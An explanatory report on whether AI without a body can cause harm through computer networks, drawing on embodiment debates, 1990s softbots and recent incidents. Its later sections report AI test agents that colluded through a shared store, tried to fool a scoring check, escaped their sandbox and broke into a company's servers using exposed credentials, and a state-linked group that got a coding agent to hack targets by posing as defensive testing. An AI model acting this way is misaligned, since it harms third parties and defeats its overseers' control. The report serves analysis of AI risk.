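# Cyberspace and financial markets as environments where AI needs no body

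## Why a missing body is thought to limit AI, and the reply from digital environments

A disembodied AI system runs on computers and has no robot body. Most AI in everyday use is disembodied, including chatbots and programs that write software or trade shares. The chatbots are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what text comes next. Because a disembodied system cannot pick up a tool or open a door, some people conclude that it cannot do much harm.

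An embodiment objection is any argument that lacking a body limits what an AI can be or do. People who worry about AI reply that computers, networks and financial markets already let a program perceive its surroundings and change them, so it can break into a computer or manipulate a price without a body. The strength of this reply depends on how serious harm can become while confined to software, and on how often it spreads to electricity, food and machinery.

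The claim that lacking a body limits AI combines two objections. One is about whether AI can have a mind without a body, and the other is about how much it can affect the world without one. A person can accept either without the other.

### Bodies and minds

The objection about minds holds that real understanding, or real agency, requires a body. A careful source for it is Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop where she gave a talk of the same title, summarises the relevant fallacy as the assumption that intelligence and learning go on exclusively inside the brain. Mitchell argues that intelligence is hard to understand unless one views the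 brain as part of a body in a particular environment, though she does not hold that something over and above the brain produces it. Her argument is about explaining intelligence and warns forecasters, but taken alone it implies nothing about what a program can do to a bank's records.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) counted the gut's nervous system as a type of brain and wrote that "we think with our whole bodies". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected related arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*. They quote the roboticist Rodney Brooks on the distance between recent advances in one aspect of AI and "sentient volitional intelligence", and they cite a 2014 discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth of AI* for the idea that a malevolent machine would need something like intent. They reply that ignorance about intelligence is no reason to relax. They argue for one side, sorting sceptical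 arguments by the mistake they find in each, and do not address the claim about bodies.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can have dangerous effects without being conscious or hostile, and that those effects depend on what it can do, which actions its operators permit, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

The objection about minds still has some force as a doubt about skill, since programs without bodies may remain unskilled if competence grows out of bodily experience. But the survey repeats an observation from Mitchell's paper that computers can fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. If so, machines should become competent first at abstract work with symbols, which is nearly all the work there is on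 a computer network.

### What a program can reach

The objection about reach is that even if an AI is intelligent, its intelligence may not be enough to get much done. The main version is the physical-bottleneck argument, which holds that large effects require slow, costly action in the physical world.

Kelly made the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. He was attacking a story in which a smarter-than-human AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced devices. Kelly replied that knowledge comes from experiments, which take calendar time. Nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn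 nothing new without a collider. He concluded that useful AIs "have to be embodied in the world" and will often have to move at its pace. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter restatement, adds data, experience and imagination to the things that intelligence cannot replace.

Kelly's examples, which are ageing, cancer, fusion and particle physics, all come from scientific discovery. Breaking into a computer requires no new fact about nature, and an attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect superhuman AI to be catastrophic, draw a similar contrast in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. Software engineers experiment constantly because changes are quick and inexpensive, whereas the builders of space probes spend a long time getting one expensive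 object right. Kelly's point still holds where software controls something slow, such as a furnace, because an attacker may have to learn how that particular machine behaves and can learn only as fast as it responds.

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith listed ways humanity might die out fairly quickly, among them nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. He wrote that a language model can "tell" a human to do things but has no way to tell a robot, and that it cannot use a banking system or change its internet address unless people build and train it to do so. He allowed that a future artificial general intelligence, a program with the full range of human abilities, might kill everyone. His claim was limited to extinction and the language models of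 early 2023. It did not cover theft or sabotage, and it left open what models could do if people built and trained them to use such systems.

Smith partly retracted this view in 2026. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he wrote that he had overlooked the obvious fact that computer code is a language too, so a model that writes sentences can also write programs from start to finish without a person at each step. He still thinks robotics is rudimentary and that AI will need humans to act for it in the physical world for years to come. He also expects economic pressure to remove people from any domain where data is plentiful, outputs are verifiable and there are no physical bottlenecks, a description that fits much software work.

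The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument from Kelly's, although readers often group the two. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain links gains in capability to effects on society, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. Those limits are as much organisational as physical. A follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, mentions the need to build products, change how organisations work and navigate regulation.

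The follow-up also makes separate arguments about jobs and misuse. The argument about jobs is that AI will spread slowly through the economy, while the one about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The essay therefore doesn't support citing the slow spread of AI as a protection against cyberattack. A company has to reorganise before AI changes its work, but an intruder needs only a company that already depends on computers.

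### Recruits, robots and keyboards

Writers who reject the objection that an AI without a body has limited reach usually reply that it could recruit people, take over robots, or act in environments where it needs no body.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky imagined AIs that recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or genuine promises and have them rent servers and property. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also mention a language model that, without trying, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade is evidence that people act on false text, but only weak evidence that they would help with something terrible. Smith had already countered in 2023 that if somebody would release a bioweapon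 for money, a human fanatic will eventually pay them to do it, so the remedy is to guard the weapon.

The reply that AI could act through robots depends on having enough capable robots. Yudkowsky and Soares think software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, and that companies might put AIs in charge of fleets of them. A forum post of April 2023, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, relies on robots more than its title suggests. (Stuxnet was code that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment; Skynet is the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.) The post answers Smith, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the writer Michael Shermer, and argues that fairly ordinary drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough to defeat humanity. Its imagined AI begins by hacking rival laboratories, but then needs years in which people automate their economies and armies, and drones, robots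 or a virus do the killing. One commenter objected that this concedes the argument, because if the danger lies in robot factories and killer drones, people can keep control of those and need not restrict intelligence itself.

The last reply is that an AI could act through the internet without allies or robots. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that can use the internet directly can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. Karnofsky argues by analogy that if a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet alone, people on Earth would be right to worry, and so they should worry about a large population of disembodied AIs. The analogy depends largely on the size of that population. Karnofsky supposes that around 2036 a company builds an AI able to do whatever a human can do remotely,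 and he estimates that the computing power used to create it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a body is one channel of influence, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

This report examines the reply from digital environments, which is the easiest of the three replies to check because people have been attacking one another through computers for decades and have left a record.

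### A house with a networked thermostat

A software environment is a computer system, network or market in which a program can observe states and change them through commands. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, used the term "softbot" for an agent that senses and acts in such an environment. A home heating system shows how a software environment connects to the physical world.

In a house with a gas boiler and a thermostat that the owner sets by phone, the app, the thermostat's settings and the manufacturer's server make up a software environment. A program with the right password can read the hall temperature and change the target with one command. The boiler, pump, radiators and their computers make up a cyber-physical system, in which computers control physical machinery. Power grids and cooling plants are larger examples. A small computer inside the boiler reads the water temperature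 and opens or shuts the gas valve. The factory equivalent is an industrial controller, which reads sensors and drives motors, valves or switches. The boiler also has a safety system, a device or rule that stops a process when it leaves safe limits. In this case it is a cut-out that stops the burner when the water gets too hot, whatever the thermostat setting. Protective relays, which disconnect faulty lines on a power grid, and trading halts on a stock exchange are also safety systems.

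A stranger who obtains the thermostat's password can turn the heating off in January from another country, and the pipes may freeze. Overheating the boiler is much harder if the cut-out works independently of the network, because it will stop the burner. The stranger also lacks process knowledge, which is an understanding of how this particular house behaves, such as how fast it cools, where the pipes run and whether a neighbour will notice. The thermostat's temperature records would give him only some of that knowledge.

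A program acting in a financial market has no physical process to learn, because prices, orders and ownership are themselves records. When it changes those records, it changes the market itself.

### The argument and its gaps

Stated as premises, the reply from digital environments is short:

1. Some serious harms need only actions that a digital interface makes available.
2. An AI can take those actions.
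3. So the lack of a body does not prevent those harms.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. The premise about harms doesn't depend on whether AI exists, so attacks by humans count as evidence for it. But human attackers have bodies, and accounts of an attack can leave out physical work such as carrying a device into a building, practising on a duplicate machine or collecting the cash. A case supports the premise only to the extent that the attack could have gone ahead without such work. Otherwise, an AI would need a human accomplice, and the argument would depend on its ability to recruit one.

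The premise about AI contains two claims, that an AI can issue commands and that it can choose the right ones. Issuing them is simple. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to continue. Sienicki and Sienicki cite two studies from 2023. ReAct had a model combine written reasoning with actions suited to the task, and Toolformer trained a model to select calls to other programs and use the results in what it wrote next. Sienicki and Sienicki say these studies establish particular forms of tool use under test conditions, but not unrestricted autonomy or reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

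Even with both premises granted, "does not prevent" is a modest conclusion. It leaves open how skilled the AI is, who gives it access and how large the harm can grow. Sienicki and Sienicki have a compact way of listing what else matters. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for its relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people delegate to it, k for coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. They do not specify F, so the formula is a checklist and yields no number. It has no separate term for a body. A robot would count as one more resource.

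Smith's "unless" applies to access. An owner may deliberately connect an AI to a bank account or a boiler, the AI may have technical access beyond its formal permission, or a person may approve its requests without examining them. Sienicki and Sienicki treat all of these as routes to real influence. They also note that operators can widen a system's access over time, so its initial limits need continuing enforcement.

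Estimating the size of the harm requires separate evidence that an initial failure would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that people could not recover. Extinction would require far more than disruption, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have set out separate conditions for it. Smith now worries about an outcome between the two. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he thinks an AI that disabled that software could leave people starving within weeks. He ranks this risk below engineered viruses because many companies make AI, so people could probably use another AI to repair the code.

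## The softbot of 1993: an agent whose world is an operating system

Etzioni's softbots came out of a dispute about how to do AI research. Brooks, then at MIT, thought that researchers who wanted to understand intelligence should build mobile robots. Etzioni, at the University of Washington, replied that an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files, users and devices, was already a real environment for an agent.

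### Brooks's case for robots

Many AI programs of the time solved problems that their builders had written out in symbols. In the classic monkey-and-bananas problem, the program received a description of boxes, bananas and which objects were above which. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that no single description of the scene suits every task, since deciding whether the bananas are rotten requires a different one. He instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors.

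He supported it with an argument from evolution. By his chronology, single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge are rather simple once a creature can move around and respond to what it senses. He also considered the opposite reading, that symbols were the key invention because progress sped up once they existed, but rejected it, arguing that robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones.

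Brooks's main evidence came from robots. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, made a model of its surroundings, planned a path inside the model and then moved. It was extremely slow, even in rooms its builders had specially arranged. Brooks's first robot, Allen, had no such model. One layer of its control program treated every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, a second picked a new random heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places. Brooks summed up the approach by saying that the world is its own best model.

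In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) gave two reasons why an intelligent system needs a body. The first was that a body tests the design. A designer who works only in simulation can assume that the sensors are good enough, but a physical robot will hit the wall if they are not. The second was that symbols that refer only to other symbols have no meaning, and Brooks argued that only physical contact with the world can give them any.

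In the same paper, Brooks recalled that Alan Turing had faced this problem in the 1940s. Turing thought learning a language would depend too much on sense organs and movement, and he recommended starting with games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. He had spent the war breaking German ciphers, so he knew how much could depend on work done entirely with symbols, although people with ships and aircraft had to act on the results.

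### Etzioni's answer

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) accepted for the sake of argument Brooks's view that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is still "neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research". He offered operating systems and databases as a complement to robots. They are cheaper to experiment with, and they spare researchers problems such as noisy sensors, which he considered peripheral. He complained that work on robots' perception and movement can crowd out the study of planning and reasoning.

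He claims that software environments are real, unlike a simulated room, which contains only what its programmer put there. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994), a report whose first version circulated in November 1992, described UNIX as too large for any agent to know completely and too changeable for an agent's knowledge to stay current. Users log in and out, people rename or delete files, and new machines join the network. A UNIX network is an external world with the continuity, surprises and history that Brooks had complained traditional AI programs lacked.

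Yet Brooks had also dismissed typed input and output as "not physically grounded", and a softbot has no other kind. He wanted a body for two reasons, honesty and meaning. A softbot passes his test of honesty without one, because a command that rests on a false belief fails, whatever the designer hoped. It meets the requirement for meaning only in part. When it uses the name of a file, it can open, copy or delete the object itself, but when it uses the name of a person, it has only text about somebody it will never meet.

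### One errand, step by step

The best-documented softbot task is sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes how the program would handle it.

1. The user fills in a form, which the program translates into a logical goal: every file that is a memo, has "budget" as its subject and does not contain the word "draft" must reach a certain person. The person's identity is still blank.
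2. The softbot's records may list one Mitchell at CMU, but that doesn't establish that there is only one. The softbot therefore runs `finger`, a command that asks a remote machine which of its users match a name. Here `finger` is a sensor, because it brings in information and leaves CMU's files as they were.
3. CMU's machine returns text listing the Mitchells. The softbot stores the names and records that the list is complete. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.
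4. With the blank filled, the softbot plans the delivery. It needs an email address and a suitable format, since a memo with diagrams should go as a finished page and not as the raw text from which a typesetting program would produce it.
5. The softbot runs `mail`, which is an effector, because Mitchell's mailbox now holds something that it did not hold before.

If a step fails, the planner goes back to its most recent choice and tries another option. It can also add steps to find missing information. For example, the directory service `netfind` requires a person's institution, so the softbot can first search bibliographic databases for a technical report that lists it.

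Etzioni and colleagues described an earlier softbot in more detail. It was called Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. They had written descriptions of more than forty UNIX commands, stating what must be true before each command runs, what it changes and what it reveals. In Rodney's records, a fact could be true, false or unknown. Because so much was unknown, the program did not finish planning before it acted. It could run a step, read the output, update its records and continue planning.

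The planner needed an explicit distinction between sensing and changing. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find a file called "core-dump", intending to delete it. A planner whose only goal is to make the statement "this file is called core-dump" true could rename the user's unfinished paper "core-dump", and the deletion would then destroy the paper. Etzioni and colleagues prevented this by marking some goals as things to find out, which the planner had to achieve without changing the fact in question.

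Etzioni and Weld thought the greatest danger of a softbot was its ability to plan. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 per cent might delete irreplaceable files, and its plan would be correct because disk use would fall. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes, but they had not implemented their safety ideas when they wrote. Softbot builders therefore already recognised that an agent without a robot body could do damage, at least to its owner's files.

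### No body, or another kind of body

Rodney has no body by Brooks's standard. Other researchers in the 1990s thought this standard confused having a body with having one made of a particular material.

Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, argued that software without a physical body can be intelligent if it is "structurally coupled" to its environment, meaning that what it can sense and do suits its surroundings and lets it detect what matters to its needs and act on it. He defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. His software example was Sumpy, a program that wandered through the directories of a UNIX system, compressed some files, backed up others and put itself to sleep when the system was busy. Franklin also counted a thermostat as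 an agent, but not a hammer or a payroll program, because with those the carpenter or the user does the acting.

A program can meet Franklin's definition, including the requirement that it have "its own agenda," without caring about anything. Franklin traced every agenda to drives that evolution or a designer had built in, and he described Sumpy's four drives as hardwired, like the thermostat's single one.

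Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria*, went further and removed agendas altogether. They defined a system X as embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can disturb X's state and some of X's possible states can disturb E's. The definition doesn't mention matter, so it applies to a bacterium in a droplet and to a program on a network. Embodiment can also vary in degree, which they proposed to measure by the complexity of the interaction, including how much can pass between X and E.

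To explore the idea, they were writing Phenomorph, a program that moves through web pages somewhat as the bacterium *E. coli* moves through water. *E. coli* alternates between swimming smoothly and tumbling into a random new direction, and it tumbles less when it meets food. In Phenomorph, the user's keywords replace food, and following links replaces swimming and tumbling. The program responded to its surroundings in varied ways but could not yet home in on the keywords.

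An obvious weakness of the definition is that a boulder in a river satisfies it, since the water wears down the boulder and the boulder diverts the water. Quick and colleagues accepted that embodiment in their sense only makes interaction possible and doesn't guarantee interesting behaviour. That gives a theory of mind very little, but it is more useful for thinking about harm, where the agent's effect on its environment is what matters. A bank's ledger can affect any program that reads it, but a program can affect the ledger only if it can write to it, directly or through something else that can. Whether Rodney has "no body" or "a software body" is then largely a choice of words. In practice, what matters is which commands it can run and what those commands change.

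The phrase "needs no body" is harder to leave loose, because people use it for three different claims:

- **No robot.** The agent needs no mechanical body of its own. This is true of softbots, which sent mail and compressed files without one.
- **No living body.** The agent needs no metabolism and nothing that it must do to stay alive. A softbot certainly runs without these. Whether anything can be a real agent without them is in dispute.
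- **No physical basis at all.** This is false. Rodney ran on computers that needed electricity, and it stopped if somebody switched them off.

A softbot depends on hardware, but less tightly than an animal depends on its body. Etzioni and colleagues noted that a softbot could log in to a remote machine, copy itself there and start running. It needs a computer, but not a particular one, so unplugging the machine where it started may not stop it.

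### Nothing at stake

The objection about living bodies comes mainly from enactivism, the school from which Franklin took the idea of structural coupling. Enactivists think mind grows out of a living thing's work to keep itself alive. A bacterium swimming towards sugar will die without food, whereas Rodney loses nothing if the memos never arrive. Enactivists conclude that a system with nothing at stake for itself is not a true agent, and that its "goal" is only the user's goal, stored in a file.

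The argument counts against robots as much as against softbots. Brooks's Allen avoided people who walked up to it, but a collision would have been a problem only for its owners. The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his Chinese room argument, a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. *Enactive artificial intelligence* recounts that he considered the objection that the program might control a robot, but he thought the robot made no substantial difference. Stevan Harnad disagreed and argued that a robot body is a crucial part of how symbols acquire meaning.

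Even if the enactivists are right that no program is a true agent, programs can still do harm. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine across a network without anyone having to start each copy. (A virus, by contrast, attaches itself to other programs or files and spreads when people use them.) A worm is not alive, and it has no understanding, no point of view and nothing at stake. It can still erase files, or make so many copies that the machines it reaches have no capacity left for their proper work.

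Theorists would disagree about how to classify the worm. Franklin put viruses among the inhabitants of software environments, alongside Sumpy. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed a definition of an agent to separate software agents from ordinary programs. Etzioni and colleagues expected some people to call viruses "degenerate cases" of softbots, and listed eight capabilities to distinguish the two, including explicit goals, planning with recovery from errors, learning, the use of human language, and the ability to move and copy themselves. A simple worm has little of this except the last ability, and that ability makes it dangerous. Enactivists would deny that the worm is an agent.

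Even if the objection about minds is correct, it therefore sets no limit on the harm a program can do, because the worm did harm without a mind.

A defender of the objection can answer that the worm's purpose came from a person with a body and reasons, who wrote and released it, so the worm resembles Franklin's hammer more than his carpenter. This is a fair limit on the example. The worm shows that the thing doing the damage needs no mind, but a mind may still be needed earlier in the chain. That offers little reassurance about the misuse of AI, because the person misusing it supplies the purpose.

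A better rejoinder is that open-ended harm, which adapts to people trying to stop it, may need more than a worm has. A worm enters only through the weaknesses its author knew about, and once administrators have repaired those, it can't spread any further, whereas a human burglar who finds the door locked tries the window. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, made a comparable point against Brooks. He agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts can go only so far.

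The rejoinder is plausible, but the requirement it sets is flexibility, and a softbot had some flexibility without having anything at stake. Rodney tried another option when a command failed. It also accepted maintenance goals, such as keeping every file in a directory readable by a group of users, and kept restoring that condition as the files changed. Rodney persisted because its program kept checking whether the condition still held, whereas an enactivist might say that only a creature with something to lose will persist.

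Rodney was not very flexible. Its designers had described its commands by hand, and when one failed, it backed up and tried an alternative without investigating why. They planned to add learning later. An administrator could have defeated it easily by changing the system in a way their descriptions did not cover. The AI agents that broke into company networks in 2025 and 2026 now provide evidence of how much a program can adapt when people actively resist it.

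## AI agents that broke into company networks in 2025 and 2026

Rodney could choose only among the forty or so commands that its designers had described to it, but an agent built on an LLM can write any command that appeared in its training text. If the command fails, the agent can read the error message and try a different one. In July 2026, agents of this kind that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, although nobody had told them to attack it.

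Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and relied on its own server logs. OpenAI, which had the records of the computers that ran the agents, published a technical report on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written to themselves and to one another. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential details.

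### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and supposed to work alone.

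According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

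The agents could communicate because their sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the store that other agents could see. It asked for help in the name of a folder, and other agents replied by naming folders of their own. METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

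### What the agents were after

Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, and any of them could have passed by submitting one. But the published ExploitGym paper describes a second check of whether the agent got its flag through the intended weakness. The agents assumed OpenAI was running this check, and hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the record of their own actions, and find out how the scoring program worked.

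OpenAI was not running the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, acknowledges that all this effort did not improve the score.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected it to hold material about the test, but accounts differ on what kind. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), treats the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also names looking up solutions as a main cause. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted clues about the scoring program, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

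METR's version is better supported because METR had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a purpose from what the agents did on its servers. But the records were so long that METR had to delegate most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught these assistants making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

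### From a stray password to the servers

The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store, which had its own connection. On 9 July they took over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the public, and used that customer's rented computer as a base.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, including credentials for the company's own systems. That afternoon an agent ran commands directly on a server. According to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours later.

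About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. It found no tampering with public models and datasets.

The reasoning that OpenAI published makes it hard to maintain that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating, a possibility that *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) had raised four weeks earlier. One agent wrote that the attack on a third party was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because of its goal. Another paused over whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. METR found that agents recognised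 the attack as outside their task but joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training runs had already used the package store to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet, and an internal team saw some of it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board then in use. The people leading the response did not realise what the message board meant, and tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI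 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and cut the agents off on 13 July, but most of the activity had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but does not know which one.

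After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents inside its network that had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI had taken nine days from the first intrusion to learn that its own agents were responsible, and it was alerted by a separate attack on its own systems. It began stopping the test's active runs on 19 July, started blocking the test altogether on 20 July, and stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

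Schneier asked how the episode differed from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its laboratory. One difference is that these agents kept going after repairs of the kind that stop a worm. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the holes it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board by a different method. They had something to build on, because OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board existed, but they still showed a flexibility that Rodney lacked.

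The agents met almost no live resistance. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the few still running did not attack it again. One mistook the errors for signs of an overloaded service and wrote that it would wait for the service to recover. This may reflect the loss of the coordinators more than what such agents can do, so the case does not show how they would fare against a security team that was actively fighting them.

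### Why a network suits such a system

A robot has to recognize objects in camera images and turn plans into movements, and both steps often go wrong. On a network, an LLM skips both steps because its commands and the computer's replies are text. Even the agents' meeting place was made of folder names. When one route into Hugging Face's data returned only a screenshot, an agent converted the image back into text and continued.

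Networks also respond quickly. An agent that tries a password learns within seconds whether it works, and the program that agents left on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. Kelly's argument that knowledge comes from experiments applies to hacking too, but an experiment in hacking takes about as long as typing a line.

The scoring program was the exception. The agents found no command that would show them how it worked, and an agent would get a result only after finishing its task. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers. The group still spent days on elaborate schemes against a check that did not exist. Having many persistent agents did not make up for being unable to experiment, as Kelly would have predicted, although the obstacle was not physical.

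A failed action sets an agent back little. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, most of which did not advance the attack. The company concluded that LLM agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. An agent may also be able to rehearse an action before taking it. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result.

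Failed attempts do leave evidence, however, and an intruder that makes many of them is easier to notice. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, said at a conference in Helsinki that his security team first saw a large number of simultaneous attempts. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of his talk, adds that some looked clumsy, but the number of simultaneous attempts soon showed that this was not an ordinary attack by a person.

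The last advantage is that copies can work in parallel and pool what they learn. After one agent confirmed the method for reading Hugging Face's private files, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined in. Agents could also hand over their work. The one that started the message board passed its notes to a newer copy with the same task and far more computing time left, and that copy went on to direct much of the group's work.

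Some agents ran experiments that ruined their own runs and produced results only the other agents could use. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

Working in parallel also caused problems. Agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but did not always obey them. One agent's programs blocked another's queue and kept running after requests to pause. The volume of their traffic had crashed the package store on 4 July and brought in the security team. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

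### What people supplied

The July attack supports the argument that AI needs no body more clearly than any attack by humans does, because no person carried a device into a building or made a decision during it. But OpenAI had provided the computers and set a hacking task, somebody had left Hugging Face credentials in public, and a Modal customer had left a program open to strangers. OpenAI's report describes the agents as able to attack "hardened production environments". The defences in this case were weaker than that phrase suggests, although the agents also found previously unknown flaws.

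The missing safeguards also matter. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, a result that favours OpenAI's own product. The test also concerns a model that misbehaves on its own, so it offers less reassurance about people who obtain a capable model and deliberately remove its safeguards. OpenAI expects criminals and states to use groups of agents deliberately.

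In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

People did a small but important share of the work. They chose the targets, built the system that fed tasks to Claude, and got it to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. They also made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from looking around to breaking in. They had to check results because Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work. Anthropic's percentage measures how much labour the operators saved, not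 whether the attack would have gone ahead without them. Anthropic also published little technical detail that outsiders could check.

At Hugging Face, the agents chose the target and made the decisions themselves, but they decided badly, since they had no use for what they were after. The 2025 operators were more dangerous, even with a less capable model, because they wanted something.

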